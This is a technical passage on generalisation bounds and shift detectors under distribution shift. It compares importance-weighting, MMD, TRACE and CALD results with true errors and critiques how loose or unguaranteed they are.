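The multiplicative bound is calculated as if every shared mistake became as common as the density ratio permits. If both networks are wrong on 1% of source examples and disagree on 3% of target examples, the bound is 0.015 + 11 × 0.01 = 0.125. The bound would be the same even if the images that became 11 times as common were ones the networks always classify correctly. Importance weighting avoids this by weighting each mistake separately.

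Importance weighting makes the sampling term larger, because McAllester's bound requires a loss between 0 and 1 and a weighted loss can be as large as 11. The proof divides the loss by 11, applies the bound and multiplies the result by 11, which also multiplies the sampling term by 11. With 40,000 examples, a divergence of 1,000 and γ = ½, the term grows from 0.05 to 0.55. A moderate shift combined with a moderate amount of training can therefore make the bound uninformative, even if neither would alone.

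### What the bounds came to

Breitholtz and Johansson tested a small convolutional network, a fully connected network and the much larger ResNet50. When the prior did not depend on the data, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks. Using part of the data to set the prior tightened the bounds greatly, and some fell below 1. The paper shows the values only in plots, so it gives no exact figure for the gap between a bound and the true error.

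The additive bound was the tightest overall, and importance weighting was nearly as tight. But the additive bound needs target labels, which Breitholtz and Johansson supplied only for comparison. A hospital that had those labels could measure the accuracy directly. Importance weighting gave the tightest bound that one can estimate without target labels.

This success is largely due to the design of the tasks, in which Breitholtz and Johansson mixed the images themselves and so knew the exact weights. With exact weights, the weighted source error equals the target error on average, so only the sampling terms can make the bound loose. A hospital would have to estimate the weights, and Breitholtz and Johansson warn that even a small mistake in them could change the bound considerably.

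The MMD bound was looser because the MMD between the source and target images was large. This distance depends only on the images, so training a better network cannot reduce it. Computing the MMD on a network's features might give a smaller distance, but covariate shift may not hold for the features, so Breitholtz and Johansson avoided them.

The plotted MMD values are also not guaranteed to be upper limits. Breitholtz and Johansson computed them on raw pixels, using a fast estimate that compares each image with only a few others and can easily fall below the true value. They also left out the sampling margin, but under their theorem it would be only about 0.03 for samples of this size. The missing norm factor is probably more serious, since nobody knows how large it is for these networks.

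They also asked whether the bounds could help developers make choices. During training, a bound was not lowest when target accuracy was highest, because further training moves the weights away from the prior and raises the divergence. The bounds tended to be lower for the architectures that performed better, but they acknowledge that three architectures are too few to show whether the bounds can be used to select a model. With larger X-ray images, ResNet50's error seemed to fall, but its bound did not consistently fall with it.

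They advise using importance weighting where overlap holds and the MMD bound otherwise. Overlap is certain when the target is a subgroup of the source, such as the women among all patients with some condition. It fails for many standard benchmarks, such as adapting from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits. Without overlap, the MMD bound has to rely on an untestable assumption about the loss.

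### Later comparisons with the true error

More recent papers report bounds next to true errors. The most extensive comparisons for image classifiers test the disagreement discrepancy bound, which differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average when its critic used logits. Checking a bound against the true error requires target labels, so these comparisons use benchmarks rather than data from new hospitals.

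Weber and colleagues also compare their certificates with measured errors, but with a Hellinger distance that is known or chosen in advance. Termehchi and colleagues similarly plot their bound for electricity demand forecasts against the measured change in loss under three kinds of artificial shift. The typical forecast error rose from about 0.05 kilowatts under small shifts to 2.7 under extreme ones, and their bound stayed finite throughout. It was also tighter than the Hellinger bound at the small shifts where the Hellinger bound applies. A finite bound on a forecasting loss can still be too loose to be useful, though, because such a loss has no natural maximum, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 1.

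### Do distances predict accuracy?

A distance that gives a loose bound might still predict accuracy well. For example, if accuracy always fell by about a third of the MMD, hospital B could estimate its accuracy from the MMD alone. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested this idea in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), using networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

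They first altered ImageNet photographs artificially, for instance with blur or noise. For each kind and strength of alteration, they measured the drop in accuracy and the distance from the original photographs, using features from the network's second-to-last layer to compute the distance. They then fitted a straight line that predicts the drop from the distance, and applied it to natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

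One of the distances was the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the two sets of features. The main alternative was the difference of confidences. A network's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to its chosen class. Suppose a network has 76% accuracy and 80% average confidence on the source, and its average confidence falls to 65% on the target. The difference of confidences is 15 points, and subtracting it from the source accuracy gives a simple estimate of 61% for the target accuracy. Using the target confidence itself as the estimate would give 65%, which is too high if the network is as overconfident on the target as on the source.

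The table gives the average absolute error of the predicted accuracy over all the networks. An error of 0.05 is 5 percentage points.

| Method | Natural shifts | New kinds of artificial shift |
|---|---|---|
| Assume accuracy does not change | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Fréchet distance | Above 0.092 | 0.039 |
| MMD | 0.10 | Below 0.076 |
| Average confidence | 0.092 | 0.076 |
| Difference of confidences, with a fitted line | 0.050 | 0.039 |

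The Fréchet distance predicted accuracy as well as the difference of confidences on artificial shifts, but worse than plain average confidence on natural ones. Distances based on a classifier trained to tell source from target data barely improved on assuming no change in accuracy. The distances probably did poorly on natural shifts because the same distance corresponds to different drops in accuracy for different kinds of shift, so a line fitted to blurred photographs predicts poorly on sketches. Using the difference of confidences directly as the estimated drop in accuracy, without fitting a line, gave an error of 0.072 on natural shifts, lower than any of the distances.

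These results are consistent with the bounds, which limit only the largest possible drop, but they show that distance alone is weak evidence about accuracy.

The difference of confidences is not a bound either. Guillory and colleagues also tried it on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen by its makers because they fool ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy was 87 points lower on average, and the method missed the true accuracy by 39 points. Fitting the line to natural shifts instead of artificial ones reduced the error to 29 points. According to Mishra and Liu, such estimators tend to overstate accuracy most when the shift is large, which is when a hospital most needs a reliable figure.

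### A bound for replacing a model

TRACE, the method of Anjidani and colleagues, bounds how much the average loss on an old scanner's films can change when a model trained on a new scanner's films replaces one trained on the old films. It adds four terms:

- the gap between the old model's loss on its training data and on new data from the same distribution;
- the same gap for the new model;
- the model change, which is the average distance between the two models' outputs on the new films, times a limit on how fast the loss changes with the output;
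- the shift penalty, which is a limit on how fast the loss changes with the film, times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new films.

Each step of the proof replaces a sample with its distribution, one model with the other, or one set of films with the other, and bounds the resulting change. By the triangle inequality, the total change is at most the sum of these bounds.

Anjidani and colleagues published the full calculation for seven runs on artificial two-class data, which formed either two round clouds of points or two interlocking half-moons. The last column shows the bound divided by the true change.

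| Data | Size of shift | Examples | True change in loss | Bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.047 | 1.73 | 37 |
| Clouds | 0.25 | 2,000 | 0.047 | 2.09 | 45 |
| Clouds | 1.0 | 2,000 | 0.710 | 32.72 | 46 |
| Half-moons | 0 | 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.57 | 34 |
| Half-moons | 0.25 | 2,000 | 0.012 | 0.81 | 70 |
| Half-moons | 1.0 | 2,000 | 0.049 | 6.41 | 131 |
| Half-moons | 2.0 | 2,000 | 0.330 | 21.54 | 65 |

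The bound held every time but was 34 to 131 times too large. Anjidani and colleagues limit each model's output scores to between −10 and 10, so with two classes the loss cannot exceed 20. The bounds of 32.72 and 21.54 are vacuous because they exceed this maximum.

These numbers are also not guarantees. As discussed earlier, the method uses the 99th percentile of the sampled slopes in place of the largest slope, and assumes that distances between features equal distances between inputs. Several other steps weaken the guarantee further:

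- A faster approximation, the Sinkhorn divergence, replaces the Wasserstein distance, and Anjidani and colleagues compute it from squared distances. If every feature vector moves by 0.1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, but the average squared distance is only 0.01.
- An alternative version uses the MMD and gets the norm from a smooth function fitted to sampled losses. Anjidani and colleagues state that this norm is not a certified upper limit.
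- The bounds in the table leave out the margins for sampling error. Each one is just the sum of the two gaps, the model change and the shift term. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula's margin for random labels alone is 1.0, more than the whole bound of 0.57 in the run without a shift.
- The formula for these margins takes the largest possible loss to be 10.7 for two classes, when it is 20. The correct margins would be almost twice as large.

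Anjidani and colleagues argue that the bound is still useful because it grows at the same rate as the true change. Their main theoretical example is a linear regression in which the inputs move by a small distance. But the algebra in their appendix implies that the difference between the two models' weights and the true change in loss are both proportional to the square of that distance. A shift one tenth as large changes the loss by one hundredth as much, while the shift penalty falls only to one tenth. The bound therefore becomes looser relative to the true change as the shift gets smaller.

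### Ranking updates

A loose bound can still rank updates correctly. On the artificial data, the rank correlation (where 1 means identical order) between a simplified TRACE score and the true change was 0.98 for the clouds and about 0.8 for the half-moons.

The most realistic test used DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. Anjidani and colleagues compared a model trained on photographs with 20 candidate replacements fine-tuned on sketches. They called a replacement harmful if it raised the loss on photographs by more than a threshold. The TRACE score had a rank correlation of 0.944 with the true change in loss. At a threshold of 0.13, where 55% of the candidates were harmful, it ranked every harmful candidate above every harmless one. A simple score based on the models' confidence did nearly as well at that threshold and equally well at the other two they report.

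This test shows little about distances between distributions, because the Wasserstein distance and the MMD were nearly the same for all 20 candidates. The ranking came almost entirely from how much each model's outputs had changed. Developers who have labelled photographs could also measure the change in loss directly. Anjidani and colleagues acknowledge that this is straightforward and present TRACE mainly as a way to find out why performance changed.

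Another DomainNet experiment gives reason for caution even there. It compared choosing paintings to label for fine-tuning by minimising the Wasserstein distance with choosing them by minimising the MMD. By the last round, the model-change term was 67 for the MMD method and 45 for the Wasserstein method, and Anjidani and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign of instability. Yet the error on photographs changed less with the MMD method in all five rounds, by 4.5 percentage points against 5.1 in the last. The paper also reports a "bound ratio" of 5 to 9 for the Wasserstein method, but this does not measure tightness because it divides the simplified score, not the bound, by the change in error in percentage points.

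### False alarms on harmless shifts

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) measures how often detectors raise an alarm about a harmless shift in the data given to tabular foundation models. These are neural networks trained on millions of artificial tables before release. A user supplies a labelled table and some new rows, and the model predicts their labels without further training.

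The study covers 14 datasets, including medical records, bank data, and features extracted from images and text. Nguyen and colleagues called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, a threshold they derived from the sampling error with 1,280 examples. Seven of the 14 shifts were harmful by this standard. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 5% of unshifted 128-row batches.

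Their own detector, CALD, works much like the critic in disagreement discrepancy. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on labelled source rows while changing its original predictions on the new batch. These aims conflict when the new rows resemble the source rows. When they don't, the model can change its predictions on the new rows without getting worse on the source rows, so CALD raises an alarm when the loss on the source rows ends up unusually low.

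The next table averages the published rates over the seven datasets in each group.

| Detector | Alarm on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Distance to nearest source rows | 86% | 14% |
| Model's confidence | 95% | 45% |
| CALD, with the model TabICL | 95% | 57% |

The MMD detector raised an alarm every time on five of the seven datasets where the shift was harmless, so a hospital that used it would keep rejecting classifiers that work. One of these five was the Adult income dataset, where accuracy was 9.4 points higher after the shift.

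CALD made fewer false alarms but was far from reliable. With TabICL, it also raised an alarm every time on the harmless shifts in the diabetes and bank data. With another model, TabPFN, it caught only 19% of the harmful batches on one medical imaging dataset. For these results, Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate using known shifted data, which a hospital would not have, although they report that a fixed rate performs about as well on average. They prove that CALD works when shifts are extreme enough, but the proof's condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they checked it.

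They explain the false alarms with the density-ratio formula from earlier. That formula does not include changes among the rows that the classifier gets right, but a detector that uses only the inputs reacts to those changes too. In an artificial example with two classes in a plane, they moved the inputs along the boundary between the classes, which does not affect accuracy. CALD raised no alarm for a small movement but did for larger ones.

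They derive a total variation bound from the same formula and remark that it is "rarely tight" on benchmark data, because real shifts seldom coincide with a classifier's mistakes. They argue this without estimating the total variation distance on their datasets. Their bound is also twice as large as necessary. They say it would be exact if the distributions differed only on the classifier's mistakes and the density changed in only one direction there, but this cannot happen, because probability added in one place must be removed from another.

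With the sharper version of the bound, without the factor of 2, a measured change in accuracy also gives a lower limit on the distance between the labelled distributions. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, accuracy fell by 83.5 points, so the distance was at least 0.835. The bound therefore could not have guaranteed an accuracy above 16.5%, even for a classifier that was perfect on the source distribution.
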